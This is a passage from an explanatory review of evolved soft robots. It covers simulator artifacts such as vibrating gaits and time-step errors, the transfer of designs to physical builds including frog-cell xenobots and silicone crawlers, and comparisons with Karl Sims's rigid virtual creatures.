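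2D-VSR-Sim sets the controller's interval in time steps, and by default the controller acts at every second step. In such a rerun, halving the time step without changing this setting would double the number of commands per second, which could alter the gait even if the original run contained no error. To keep the same 1/30-second interval, the controller would have to act at every fourth step.

Evolution Gym also has safeguards against bodies folding through themselves. When a spring stretches or shrinks by more than 25%, or 3% in rigid voxels, the program moves its ends to reduce the strain. Bhatia and colleagues warn that very strong muscle commands can still overcome this correction.

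The program deducts 3 points and restarts the test only when a body folds so badly that its colliding pairs of non-neighboring surface voxels outnumber its surface voxels. A solid 5 × 5 robot has 16 surface voxels, so it needs at least 17 colliding pairs to trigger the penalty. Smaller overlaps carry no penalty, so researchers still need to look for them in a suspicious gait.

### Physical robots that travel by vibrating

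A vibrating gait can work outside a simulator. In *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots*, Rieffel and Mouret (2018) built a robot 13 centimeters long and weighing 89 grams from six carbon rods held in place by 24 springs. A structure like this, in which tension holds separate rigid parts together, is called a tensegrity. Three of the rods each carried a small motor that spun an off-center weight, shaking the robot.

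Rieffel and Mouret searched for good motor speeds on the physical robot, using Bayesian optimization rather than evolution. This method builds a statistical model from the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. After 30 trials of three seconds each, the robot typically moved at 11.5 centimeters per second. The best gait reached 15 centimeters per second, or 1.15 body lengths per second.

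To test whether the springs helped, they built a rigid copy with the same dimensions and motors. Its typical speed after training was 7.1 centimeters per second, about 60% of the flexible robot's. The ends of the flexible robot's rods moved up and down by 2.3 centimeters, compared with 1.0 for the rigid copy. A soft structure can therefore amplify small vibrations and turn them into faster travel, so vibration alone does not show that a simulated gait is an artifact.

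The physical robot also used a lot of energy to move this way. It drew 3.5 watts at top speed, or about 262 joules for each kilogram moved one meter. Rieffel and Mouret compare this with more than 100 joules for a mouse and about 3 for a car or motorcycle. The high energy use is consistent with the suggestion that vibration evolves more readily when energy use isn't penalized.

Rieffel and Mouret found that slightly different motor speeds could greatly change how the robot moved, and that many combinations of speeds near full power made it tumble or spin. They also describe an earlier robot by Böhm and Zimmermann, driven by a single oscillating electromagnet, that could switch between moving forward and backward when the electromagnet's frequency changed. A simulated vibrating robot could therefore be physically possible and still move in the wrong direction once built.

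In *Automated design of soft-rigid hybrid robots for dynamic locomotion* (2026), researchers replayed the same sequence of on-off commands at different speeds on a physical robot with soft and rigid parts. It traveled fastest at 11 cycles per second, nearly as fast at 10 and 12, and more slowly the further the frequency was from this range. The optimization method had chosen 10 cycles per second, close to the measured peak.

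Fast rhythms can therefore still work after a robot is physically built, at least in one robot whose body suited them. But the difference in size limits the comparison with 2D-VSR-Sim. Moving the sides of a 3-meter voxel by 60 centimeters 15 times per second would require them to average 9 meters per second. A small robot can vibrate at the same frequency with much slower movements and far less power.

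### Gaits that slowed down on new ground

A gait can depend on the exact surface where it evolved, even if its muscles are reasonable. Daly, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness for Free*, tested this in 2D-VSR-Sim with a two-legged robot of five voxels. Its three columns of muscle followed sine waves. The search adjusted five numbers: the size and frequency of the waves and the timing of each column. Fitness was horizontal speed in either direction.

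The researchers compared two search methods on six surfaces, including flat ground, several patterns of spikes, and a valley. The first, CMA-ES, repeatedly samples around its current best estimate and concentrates on the highest score. The second, a quality-diversity algorithm, keeps an archive of varied gaits, as MAP-Elites does. Its archive had room for 100 combinations of how much the robot's body squashed and how much it rocked. Each method had 2,000 evaluations per run, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times on each surface.

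CMA-ES found the faster gait on every original surface, but most of these gaits lost much of their speed when the researchers moved them to other surfaces without further tuning. Gaits from the valley were the main exception, and they sped up elsewhere because the valley was harder to cross. The archives usually lost less speed, and all those evolved on uneven surfaces did better on flat ground.

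However, the test favored the archives, because the researchers retested only one gait for CMA-ES but the whole archive for the quality-diversity method, and reported the archive's fastest result on the new surface. With up to 100 gaits, an archive was more likely to contain one that worked well, even if every gait was fragile. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the archive's best gait on the old surface was not necessarily its best on the new one. The experiment supports keeping a varied collection and choosing from it after a change, but it does not show that the individual gaits were more robust.

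Maintaining variety does not always reduce speed on the original surface. In the 2021 study, Medvet and colleagues also tested an algorithm that kept different groups of robots from competing directly. Across its variants, the best robot in a typical run traveled 144 to 280 meters, compared with 89 to 139 meters for CMA-ES and a standard genetic algorithm. The search had 30,000 evaluations and at least 70 numbers to adjust, so variety may have kept it from settling too early on a mediocre design. Daly and colleagues had only five numbers to adjust and far fewer evaluations, so concentrating on one promising gait was a better way to increase speed.

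Changes to a robot's material can slow it as much as changes to the ground. When Medvet and colleagues retested their evolved controllers on 16 new terrains, the robots lost about 60% of their original speed on average. They also lost about 60% on flat ground when the researchers altered body properties that had stayed fixed during evolution. A physical robot will almost certainly differ from its simulation in several such properties at once.

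Testing on new terrain does not reveal every weakness, because the same simulated muscles drive the robot on every surface. A gait that depends on instant changes in rest length could work on all six of Daly and colleagues' surfaces and still fail with a real actuator. Researchers could check for this by slowing the muscles' response in the simulator and retesting the fastest gait and the whole archive.

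## What happened when later soft designs were built

Some doubts about an odd gait can only be settled by building the robot. Since 2020, researchers have built a handful of automatically designed soft robots, including some made of living frog cells.

### Evolved designs made of frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved bodies in VoxCAD's physics engine and made one of them from the skin and heart muscle of frog embryos. The organisms built this way became known as xenobots. Each simulated body fit in an 8 × 8 × 7 grid, where each position could be empty, passive or contractile. The researchers ran evolution 100 times, for 1,000 generations each, scored each body by how far its center of mass moved in ten seconds, and kept the best body from each run.

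In the first attempt, the simulated robots moved on dry land, and the timing of every muscle voxel could evolve. The best designs consisted entirely of muscle, even though the algorithm also favored bodies with fewer muscle voxels. They bounded, with no part of the body touching the ground for 47% of the gait cycle. The living tissue could not do this. It was slightly too heavy to float in its dish of water and always kept part of its underside on the bottom.

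The bounding gaits failed to transfer because the simulation modeled the wrong surroundings and muscles. The gaits were not necessarily exploits, since a body with strong muscles on dry land might well bound.

For the second attempt, according to Kriegman's dissertation, the researchers cut gravity to about 1% of normal, added drag, and slowed the muscles from five cycles per second to two. They also stopped evolving the muscle timing. Each new lineage received random timings that its descendants kept, so evolution could improve a body only by rearranging its voxels. The new champions touched the floor 93.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% before. They were slower, but their shapes varied more and they used passive tissue.

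The researchers also made the simulated voxels half as stiff and five times as long as before, to save computing time by allowing a longer time step. If the voxels' density stayed the same, the step could be about seven times as long (5 × √2) under VoxCAD's published rule.

### Fourteen rejected designs

Before building anything, Kriegman and colleagues put the 100 champions through two filters. The noise filter made 20 copies of each design, randomly shifted the timing of every muscle voxel in each copy, and ranked the designs by how fast they still moved. The build filter then took the designs in that order and rejected any that failed one of three requirements:

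- The top and bottom layers each had to consist of a single tissue, because the researchers assembled the organisms in layers.
- Gaps had to be at least two voxels wide, because living tissue closes narrow ones.
- At least half the body had to be passive.

The 14 most robust designs all failed. Twelve had too much muscle, ten had gaps that were too narrow, and four had mixed layers. The best design from run 52, ranked fifteenth, was the first to pass, and the researchers built it. The sixteenth and the last designs also failed, but the published ranking omits the 83 between them.

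Three of the 14 designs failed only because they exceeded the limit on muscle. That limit was meant to save energy and leave room for other kinds of cells later, so people could probably have built those three. They would have been useful tests because they had withstood the noise better than the design that passed.

### Right side up and upside down

Frog skin can grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that push water. In early trials, the researchers made spheres with cilia and no muscle, and all of them moved in unpredictable directions. A copy of an evolved design might therefore have traveled the right way by luck, without help from its muscles. To prevent this, the researchers injected the embryos with RNA that stops cilia from forming.

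The researchers then built six copies of the design, each less than a millimeter wide and containing about 5,000 cells, and shaped them by hand with forceps and a hot wire. The copies matched the design only roughly, and in images of a labeled organism, the largest mismatch between the real and simulated tissue averaged 38% of the body's diameter.

Each organism had four or five ten-minute trials. Five of the six clearly moved in the predicted direction, and the sixth barely moved. The researchers counted a direction as correct if it was forward rather than backward, left or right. If all four directions were equally likely, at least five of six organisms would go forward by chance in about one in 200 experiments.

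Turning the organisms upside down was a good control because it kept the same cells and muscles but changed which surface pushed against the dish. Both the simulated design and the organisms traveled a much shorter distance when inverted. Only one of the six organisms still moved appreciably on its back, probably because its heart muscle lay closer to that side than in the others.

The reported p-value for this control (2.6 × 10⁻⁵) is too low. With six organisms, a one-sided test of this kind can't produce a p-value below 1 in 64, or about 0.016. The researchers got the lower figure by counting repeated trials of the same organism as separate evidence, which they chose not to do when they analyzed direction. For two organisms, they also compared a single inverted trial with every upright one. The effect is probably real, but the evidence comes from six organisms made from one design.

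The simulated and real directions of travel agreed even though the simulation was wrong about the muscles in several ways. Simulated muscle expanded as well as contracted, while heart tissue only contracts. It also cycled about twice as fast as the real tissue. The living muscle cells synchronized, although the simulation had given them random timing. The direction of travel therefore seems to depend more on the broad layout of the body than on precise timing. The statistical comparisons did not cover speed.

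### Carrying and throwing

Kriegman and colleagues also evolved bodies for other tasks, including carrying a small object. The program scored each body by how far the object moved and ended the test if the object sank into the floor, the usual sign of contact. But in the simulated water, the object was so light that it could touch the floor without sinking in, and most of the evolved bodies pushed or dragged it instead of carrying it. To prevent this, the researchers required every body to have an internal pouch around the object.

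The researchers also anticipated that in a short pushing test, a body could score by falling onto the object and knocking it forward, so they extended the test from 10 to 30 seconds.

None of the designs could throw until the researchers let muscle timing evolve again and rewarded a large surface area, which encouraged limbs. Three of five runs then produced throwers, but these were made entirely of muscle and failed the build filter. The carrying, pushing and throwing designs therefore remain untested in living tissue.

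### Crawlers with slipping feet

In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022) used reinforcement learning and a more detailed simulator than the frog-cell project, in which evolution worked with a crude model of muscle. Each robot had a plastic disk with three to six inflatable silicone legs, placed in any of eight positions and connected to three air-pressure regulators. There were 6,972 distinct possible designs.

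One neural network learned to control all of them. At first the program practiced on every design equally often. It then gradually favored the better ones, choosing a design ω with probability

p(ω) = e^(βR(ω)) / Σ e^(βR),

where R is the distance the design last crawled, in centimeters, and the sum covers all designs. When β is 0, every design is equally likely. When β is 1, a design that crawls 2 centimeters farther than another is about seven times as likely to get the next practice run. Raising β narrowed the search until one design remained.

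The simulator used the finite element method, which divides a body into many small pieces and solves the equations of elasticity across them. This is usually too slow for learning, so the researchers recorded how the legs of 256 designs deformed and then limited the simulated legs to combinations of those deformations. They warned that the search could exploit errors in this shortcut, and checked the shortcut against the full model on four test designs. They also inflated a real leg, measured how it bent, and adjusted the simulated pressures to match, which they say greatly improved transfer to the real robot.

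Schaff and colleagues built the five best designs, L1 to L5, and a four-legged robot designed by experts. They tested each robot five times. In 20 seconds, L1 to L4 traveled farther than the experts' robot, and L5 traveled about as far. L1 went 2.3 times as far. L1 and L4 came within about a centimeter of their simulated distances, allowing for variation between trials, but L2, L3 and L5 fell well short of theirs.

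Most of the shortfall came from slipping. At the start of each cycle, the hind legs inflated while the front legs were supposed to hold the robot in place. The front feet gripped well in simulation but slid backwards on the real surface, so the robot lost a little distance with every step.

Choosing the best five of 6,972 designs may have made this worse, since designs that the simulator overestimates are more likely to reach the top. The experts' robot, which did not come from the search, traveled farther in reality than in simulation. Schaff and colleagues explain that robot's result differently, saying that its symmetrical gait depended on small differences in friction that the simulator handled poorly. Both explanations could be right, and six robots are too few to distinguish between them.

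L1 also moved unexpectedly. Its lopsided body rolled to one side and tipped the front leg onto its edge, so the leg slid forward instead of pushing the robot back. L1 slipped back 0.7 centimeters per step, compared with 1.2 for the experts' robot. Schaff and colleagues attribute this to the smaller contact area under the tilted leg, but their simulator used Coulomb friction, which ignores contact area. The simulated leg more likely slid because it carried less weight. On the real robot, the smaller area could have reduced the grip further and helped the gait. Tilting the front leg did not guarantee good transfer, though, since L2 and L5 also did it and still lost distance.

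### Holes that turned into legs

In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent instead of trial and error. Their simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in any part of the design would affect the robot's speed. The program then changes every part at once in the direction that should make the robot faster. It produced a walking design after ten simulations, in less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

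The simulated robot was a flat rectangle, 20 by 14 centimeters, with 64 round holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. The program could move the holes and patches and resize the holes, which gave it 320 numbers to adjust. When the researchers instead let it adjust each particle of material directly, the body's shape did not change.

Holes are awkward for this method because removing material is a sudden change, and gradients need gradual ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore made the material thinner toward the center of each hole. At distance d from the center of a hole of radius r, a particle had a fraction

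(d/r)²

of its normal mass, and the program deleted particles whose fraction fell below 0.1. Only the inner 32% of the radius was therefore truly empty. As a hole moved, the material around it thinned or thickened smoothly, and the program could follow the effect on speed.

The first random body only moved up and down. Over nine revisions, the holes moved toward the rear or merged, opening gaps in the body, and muscle gathered along the front edges of what remained, which gave the robot legs. In 100 runs from different starting bodies, the program repeatedly produced robots with two or three backward-slanting legs, although the fitness function had no term for legs. The average speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. It fell to 0.31 with the muscles fixed in their starting positions, and to 0.08 with the holes fixed instead.

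The holes were less surprising, because every design began with them. But some remained inside the finished bodies, which gave the robots a porous look that few engineers would have chosen.

Matthews and colleagues built the final design from their first run and the random body it had started from. They did not first screen the 100 results for robustness. Both robots were silicone, a quarter of their simulated size, with muscles inflated through a single air inlet. The optimized robot, tested in six one-minute trials, traveled significantly farther per trial than the random one, tested in five (p < 0.01). With so few trials, a p-value that low means the optimized robot traveled farther in nearly all of the 30 possible pairings of its trials with the random robot's.

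This is good evidence that the optimization improved the real robot, but it does not show how closely the robot matched its simulation, because the statistical test compared two physical robots. The real muscles also pulsed twice per second, while the simulated ones cycled about six times per second.

The researchers also adapted the physical experiment to the simulator. They coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and raked the cornstarch into fine grooves before each trial. They used rails to keep the physical robot straight because the simulated one was two-dimensional and could not turn, though the physical robot could also walk without rails.

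The builders also had to change the body. Silicone is either present or absent, so they emptied each hole out to about 41% of its radius and filled the rest with solid material. The simulated material at that edge had only 17% of its normal mass, so the real robot was relatively heavier and stiffer around every hole. They also replaced muscle near the outer edges with passive silicone. When they later added this restriction on muscle to the program and started from the same random body, it produced the same design, so this change, at least, had not made the design worse.

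### Robots that change shape or come apart

*Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) includes a study of a shape-changing robot whose simulated material was deliberately too heavy and stiff. An automated search varied the robot's shape, orientation and muscle timing on flat and sloping ground. The researchers discarded the slow results and used the faster ones to design a single physical robot. While building prototypes, they measured what the real actuators could do and added those limits to the simulator.

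The finished robot rolled on flat ground with its inner bladder inflated. When the bladder deflated, the robot flattened and inched up slopes of about 14 degrees. Its feet changed their friction as silicone bladders pushed out through a fabric cover. Such feet make the robot less dependent on the small differences in grip that had caused trouble for the silicone robots that moved backwards and for three of the learned crawlers. The inching gait still failed on loose ground, where the robot had to become round again and roll.

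Physical robots made of separate voxels remain rare, partly because the joints between different soft materials tend to fail. In the 2023 paper *Reconfigurable, Multi-Material, Voxel-Based Soft Robots*, Legrand, Terryn and colleagues addressed this with polymers whose chemical bonds can break and re-form. They assembled a gripper, took it apart, and used its voxels to build a walking robot. Both behaved much like their simulations, with an error of 10.4% in the best case. The study focused more on the material and how to assemble it than on unexpected gaits.

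More recent builds have moved away from bodies made entirely of soft voxels. Yu, Matthews and colleagues used legged modules in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (2025), and the 2026 robot that ran best near its optimized frequency combined soft and rigid parts. Song and colleagues' 2026 list of physical advances in voxel robots gave examples from 2020 to 2023.

### Why some designs transferred

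| Study | Search method | Designs built and tested | What matched | What did not match or was not compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegman and colleagues, frog cells | Evolution | One, in six copies | Direction in five copies, and weaker movement upside down | One copy barely moved, and one still moved when inverted |
| Powers, shape-changing robot | Automated search | One | Rolling when round, inching when flat | Slow candidates stayed in simulation |
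| Schaff and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Five, plus an expert design | Distance for L1 and L4 | L2, L3 and L5 slipped and fell short |
| Matthews and colleagues | Gradient descent | One, plus a random body | The optimized body walked and the random one barely moved | The statistical test did not compare real and simulated speed |

More realistic simulation probably helped the frog-cell design and the learned crawlers. Bounding gaits disappeared once the simulation included water, and measuring a real leg improved the crawlers. But the frog-cell researchers changed gravity, drag, muscle speed and muscle timing together, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Matthews and colleagues succeeded with a two-dimensional simulator by making the real floor more like the simulated one.

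There is only limited evidence that rejecting fragile designs improves transfer to physical robots. Only the frog-cell study ranked its designs by resistance to noise, and it built none of the low-ranked designs from its second attempt, so those might also have moved in the predicted direction. The noise affected only muscle timing, so the ranking could not identify designs that depended on a particular level of friction. The crawlers and the gradient-designed robot were not filtered this way, and some of them transferred well.

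Simple designs are easier to build. One air inlet drove the gradient-designed robot, and three pressure regulators drove the crawlers, whereas the earlier silicone quadruped needed many muscles to be timed separately, which its builders could not do. But simple robots did not always behave as predicted, since the small silicone robots that moved backwards were also very simple.

The standard for success also varied. The frog-cell organisms had to travel within the correct 90-degree quadrant, and the gradient-designed robot had to outperform a body that hardly moved. Only the crawlers had to match a simulated distance, and three of the five did not. All five moved forward, so they would have passed by the frog-cell standard.

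Success rates are hard to calculate because researchers usually build only the designs they expect to work and say little about the rest. The frog-cell study is unusual in listing 14 rejected designs and the reasons for rejecting them, but its researchers tested only one of 100 champions, so the share that would have moved as predicted could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Building a few rejected designs alongside the chosen one would narrow that range and show whether the filters work. Reusable voxels like Legrand and colleagues' could make such tests cheaper, because the material from a failed robot could go into the next one.

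## How the soft-body record compares with the rigid-body record

Most of the ways soft robots have scored well without doing what researchers wanted had appeared earlier in rigid creatures. Karl Sims saw several in 1994 in creatures made of jointed blocks, and researchers found others when they rebuilt his system on ordinary computers.

### Earlier cases in rigid creatures

Sims first used the plain Euler method in his simulation. Lehman and colleagues recount that it worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. With this method, a part that oscillates ten times as fast gains false energy about 100 times as quickly.

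A fault in the collision code helped some of Sims's jumpers by throwing a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way. In other runs the program handled momentum wrongly, and creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddles they had evolved. Some of the stiff soft-bodied swimmers that Corucci and colleagues evolved also gained thrust when parts of their bodies struck each other. It is less clear that this thrust came from an error, because a sudden knock could propel a swimmer through the simulated water even if the program worked correctly.

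On land, Sims measured average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to get farther.

Peter Krcah later bred rigid creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored creatures by the maximum height of their center of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but also a few tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, and some very tall creatures did almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. The foot can rise about as high as the pole is long, so a 70-centimeter pole would be enough to score ten times as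 high as a 7-centimeter jump.

In 1999 and 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. When they scored the distance moved by the center of mass, some swimmers gave a single push and coasted to a halt. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the center of mass without any swimming. Soft robots later unfolded in much the same way to reach out of a cage, but they were scored on how far any voxel got, so unfolding was a valid solution.

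| Type of fault | Rigid creatures | Soft robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too long for the movement | Sims's swimmers gained speed by twitching | Robots of a few cells sank deep into the floor between steps |
| Collision force that adds energy | Sims's jumpers touched two corners together and shot upward | The floor pushed the same few-celled robots out too hard |
| Falling counts as travel | Sims's tall creatures toppled or somersaulted | Very soft robots sprawled as they settled, and some walkers dived at the end of the test |
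| Height counts as jumping | Krcah's towers stood still, and his pole creatures toppled | No close counterpart, since the soft-robot studies mostly scored distance |
| One burst counts as steady travel | Taylor and Massey's swimmers pushed once and coasted | In short tests, robots that started fast and then fell or veered off often beat steady ones |

The soft-body and rigid-body records also share gaits that have no known fault. Some of Sims's walkers pushed or pulled themselves along like inchworms, and others rocked forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Taylor and Massey report that Josh Bongard and Chandana Paul found more symmetrical rigid crawlers to be more efficient by several measures. The later voxel study that described symmetry as a law-like pattern measured only speed.

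### Letting the body settle

To stop creatures from scoring by falling, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's center of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then started measuring.

Kriegman and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2019 study of small silicone designs, letting each simulated robot settle under gravity for 552 time steps, or 0.25 seconds. The program then recorded its position and switched on the muscles. The pause was long enough because an object falls 2 centimeters, the full height of these robots, in 0.064 seconds. With the same fixed pause, a tall body could still be falling when the measurement began, since a drop of one meter takes 0.45 seconds and toppling takes even longer. Sims's rule avoids this by waiting until the body is at rest.

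Cheney and colleagues measured distance from the start of the simulation, and their 2013 paper describes no settling period. Their graphs of the best robots run from 0 to 4 body lengths, so a fall that moved a robot even half a body length could have changed the ranking, especially in early generations. But the repeating gaits they describe clearly involved more than falling.

Settling removes only the falls that gravity causes by itself. Krcah's pole creatures started their fall with a kick, so they would have stayed upright during settling. The soft walkers that dived at the end of a test would also have kept their extra distance. Catching these falls requires a different score. Taylor and Massey tried the distance moved by the body part that moved least. A tower that topples about its foot gains almost nothing on that measure, but a creature that somersaults clear of its starting place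 still gains distance.

### What softness adds

The few-celled robots in VoxCAD had long time steps because they were small, so evolution changed the accuracy of the simulation along with the body. Taylor and Massey's rigid creatures came close to this, although their time step was fixed at 0.05 seconds. Some evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step. When the engine could not solve for the forces that hold the joints together, it assigned wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

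With a time step of 0.05 seconds, a limb that swings once every two seconds gets 40 steps per swing, about as many as VoxCAD's published rule gives its fastest bond. A limb that swings five times a second gets only four. The two engines work differently, so the same number of steps does not guarantee the same accuracy, but in both the error grows with ω·dt, the angular frequency of the motion times the time step. The rigid creatures raised this product by moving faster, and the few-celled robots raised it by shrinking, which lengthened the time step.

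Only the second route is new, and it came from a rule in the program. A rigid-body simulator that chose its time step by counting blocks would have the same weakness. By the time Sims published his work, his simulator estimated its integration error and adjusted the time step to match, so faster movement led to smaller steps.

One lasting difference is that soft bodies vibrate internally, unlike rigid blocks, and the simulator can model this vibration inaccurately. The size, stiffness and density of the voxels set a lattice's natural frequencies. If evolution can alter any of these properties, it can make the simulation less accurate even in a robot that barely moves.

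Soft bodies also touch the ground at many points. A robot of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels can rest on up to 100 of them, and the load on each changes as the body bends. But an exploit doesn't need many contacts. Sims's jumpers needed only two corners, and the vibrating soft robots had only a few cells.

Spread-out contact matters more for errors in the friction model, which can make a built robot behave differently from its simulation even without an exploit. The silicone robots that moved backwards may be an example. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of robots in general, lists contacts, deformations and variations in material among the things that remain hard to simulate. Contacts are a problem for rigid robots too, but deformations and variations in material affect soft robots most.

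Evolved virtual creatures have had muscles with no power supply from the beginning. Sims limited the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected, but he did not limit or penalize the energy his creatures used. He suggested dividing distance by energy consumed as a future measure of fitness. Voxel muscles also have a limit on force but no limit or penalty on energy use.

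The two kinds of muscle scale differently. If a creature doubles in length, width and height, it weighs eight times as much. Under Sims's rule, each joint becomes four times as strong, so the work it can do in one swing, per unit of body weight, falls by half. A soft robot enlarged by adding voxels has eight times as many muscles, each as strong as before, so its work per unit of weight stays the same. Free energy therefore helps large soft bodies more than large rigid ones, at least under these rules.

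### Whether softness widens the reality gap

When Kriegman and colleagues built their silicone robots in 2019, they wrote that the reality gap might or might not be wider for soft robots than for rigid ones. Soft bodies are harder to simulate and to control precisely. But they may tolerate errors better, because a soft foot molds itself to the ground, so the simulator does not have to reproduce the exact shape of the surface.

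Many researchers consider simulation the main difficulty with soft robots. *Behavioral Repertoires for Soft Tensegrity Robots* (2020) calls soft robots "incredibly difficult to simulate" accurately, and notes that two well-known soft-body simulators had produced transferable results only in very limited contexts. Howison and colleagues say that a general-purpose engine such as Voxelyze can be less accurate than a model built for a specific problem. *SOFTMAP* (2026) attributes a persistent gap between simulation and reality to nonlinear material behavior that simulations leave out. *RAFL* (2026) points out that many studies that optimize a robot's shape keep the simulator's physics fixed and do not check whether it stays accurate as the shape changes.

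That last point matters for evolution, which tests thousands of shapes in one simulator. A stiffness value tuned to match one body may be wrong for the next. However, most of these statements come from the introductions to papers that offer a remedy for the gap, and none of them reports a measured comparison of soft and rigid robots.

Some physical results support the more hopeful view. In *Surrogate compliance modeling enables reinforcement learned locomotion gaits for soft robots*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a robotic turtle with soft, shape-changing limbs. They used a rigid-body simulator with added variables to represent the bending of the soft parts. The learned gaits transferred directly to the real turtle, which also walked on gravel, grass and mud. Training this robot evidently did not require a detailed model of the soft material, but the result does not show that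 a simulator without the extra variables would have worked as well.

A flexible robot of rods and tendons gives similar evidence. In *Morphology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2025), controllers trained only in simulation made a physical robot follow a straight line and turn both ways without further tuning. The simulated tendons were modeled as ideal springs, but the stiffness of the real ones varied with how far they stretched and whether they were being loaded or released. The real robot moved at different speeds from the simulated one but followed similar paths. The researchers attribute some of this tolerance to their controller, which relies on local information from each part of the body. The study had no rigid robot for comparison, so it is unclear how much the flexible body contributed.

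In both projects, people designed the body, and reinforcement learning adjusted only how it moved. The search therefore could not shape a body to exploit an error in the simulator, as evolution did with the few-celled robots.

A soft foot that flattens against a bump makes the bump's exact shape matter less, but it also increases the contact area, which the Coulomb friction model leaves out. For example, the silicone quadruped that Kriegman and colleagues built had a leg that stuck to the floor. Softness probably makes a robot more tolerant of errors in the shape of the ground and less tolerant of errors in friction, so whether softness helps may depend on which error is larger.

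A good test would be to build a soft robot and a rigid copy, simulate both, and compare the simulation errors. Rieffel and Mouret built such a pair, but they searched for gaits on the physical robots, so their experiment compared the robots' speeds and didn't test which was easier to predict.

### What the counts of built robots show

Kriegman and colleagues listed 24 earlier projects, dated 1994 to 2019, that had transferred controllers or bodies from simulation to reality. The projects used 63 bodies in total, and 15 of the projects used only one each. Two projects with soft voxels account for ten of the 63. The 2019 study added 108 soft voxel bodies, bringing the soft voxel total to 118 out of 171.

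| | Projects | Bodies | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voxel robots, including the 2019 study | 3 | 118 | 3 |
| All others, mostly rigid | 22 | 53 | 82 |

These totals count what people built, whether or not it behaved as predicted, so they do not show that soft designs transfer better. They include five bodies from the damage-recovery project, whose silicone robot never walked, and the 99 small silicone designs that nobody tested in motion. The projects also differed in method. All three voxel projects varied the body and kept one controller, while most of the others built a single body, and about half of those tried more than one controller on it.

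The closest rigid counterparts to the silicone robots are three crawlers that Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved and built in 2000 from bars and linear motors. Their simulator treated the robot as if it were at rest in every frame, which works only for slow movement. According to Taylor and Massey, the physical crawlers moved in qualitatively the same way as the simulated ones, but by different amounts. The silicone robots were also slow enough for momentum to matter little, yet the best two moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. This is only weak evidence that soft contact is harder to simulate, because the comparison covers three rigid robots and nine soft ones from different groups using different simulators.

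### Which kind of body produces more exploits

The published cases cannot show whether exploits are more common in soft-bodied or rigid-bodied robots, mainly because of how researchers collected them. Lehman and colleagues requested anecdotes through digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts came from the people who ran the experiments, so they are good evidence that these exploits happened, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because a dull bug was less likely to be submitted or selected.

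The collection includes five of the rigid cases described above (Sims's fallers, twitching swimmers and corner-touching jumpers, and Krcah's towers and pole creatures) and one soft case, the few-celled robots. Nobody has counted how many experiments used each kind of body, so these numbers don't show which kind produces exploits more often. If researchers had run equal numbers of experiments with each, exploits would be five times as common in rigid bodies. If they had run ten times as many with rigid bodies, exploits would be twice as common per experiment in soft ones.

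Most of the individual cases lack numbers too. Cheney and colleagues ran each version of their 2013 experiment 35 times, but their paper does not mention robots shrinking to a few cells, and the later anecdote does not give the number of runs in which this happened. Sims's published description likewise covers the improved simulator, with a general warning that evolving creatures will find any energy leak. Taylor and Massey were more open about their failures but gave no totals, writing that creatures "sometimes" exploded and that one-push swimmers took over "in many cases".

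Lehman and colleagues give several reasons for these gaps: journals expect an account of the final, successful experiment, the bug was often unrelated to the research question, and many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report. They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. Such a survey would be useful, but it would rely on memory and count surprises instead of measuring the share of runs that contained an exploit.

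Exploits in soft bodies may also be easier to miss. When the joints of a rigid creature fail, its parts visibly fly apart. A soft robot wobbles anyway, so a little extra energy at each landing can look like an ordinary bounce. This difference does not always hold. Sims's twitching swimmers were rigid but stayed in one piece. The biologist Tom Ray bred rigid creatures whose parts flew off and then returned, because he liked the effect.

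Taylor and Massey's program counted the engine's instability warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation once the count passed a threshold. Publishing such counts for both soft and rigid bodies would supply some of the missing numbers by showing how often each kind triggered warnings, although a robot can gain energy without triggering one.
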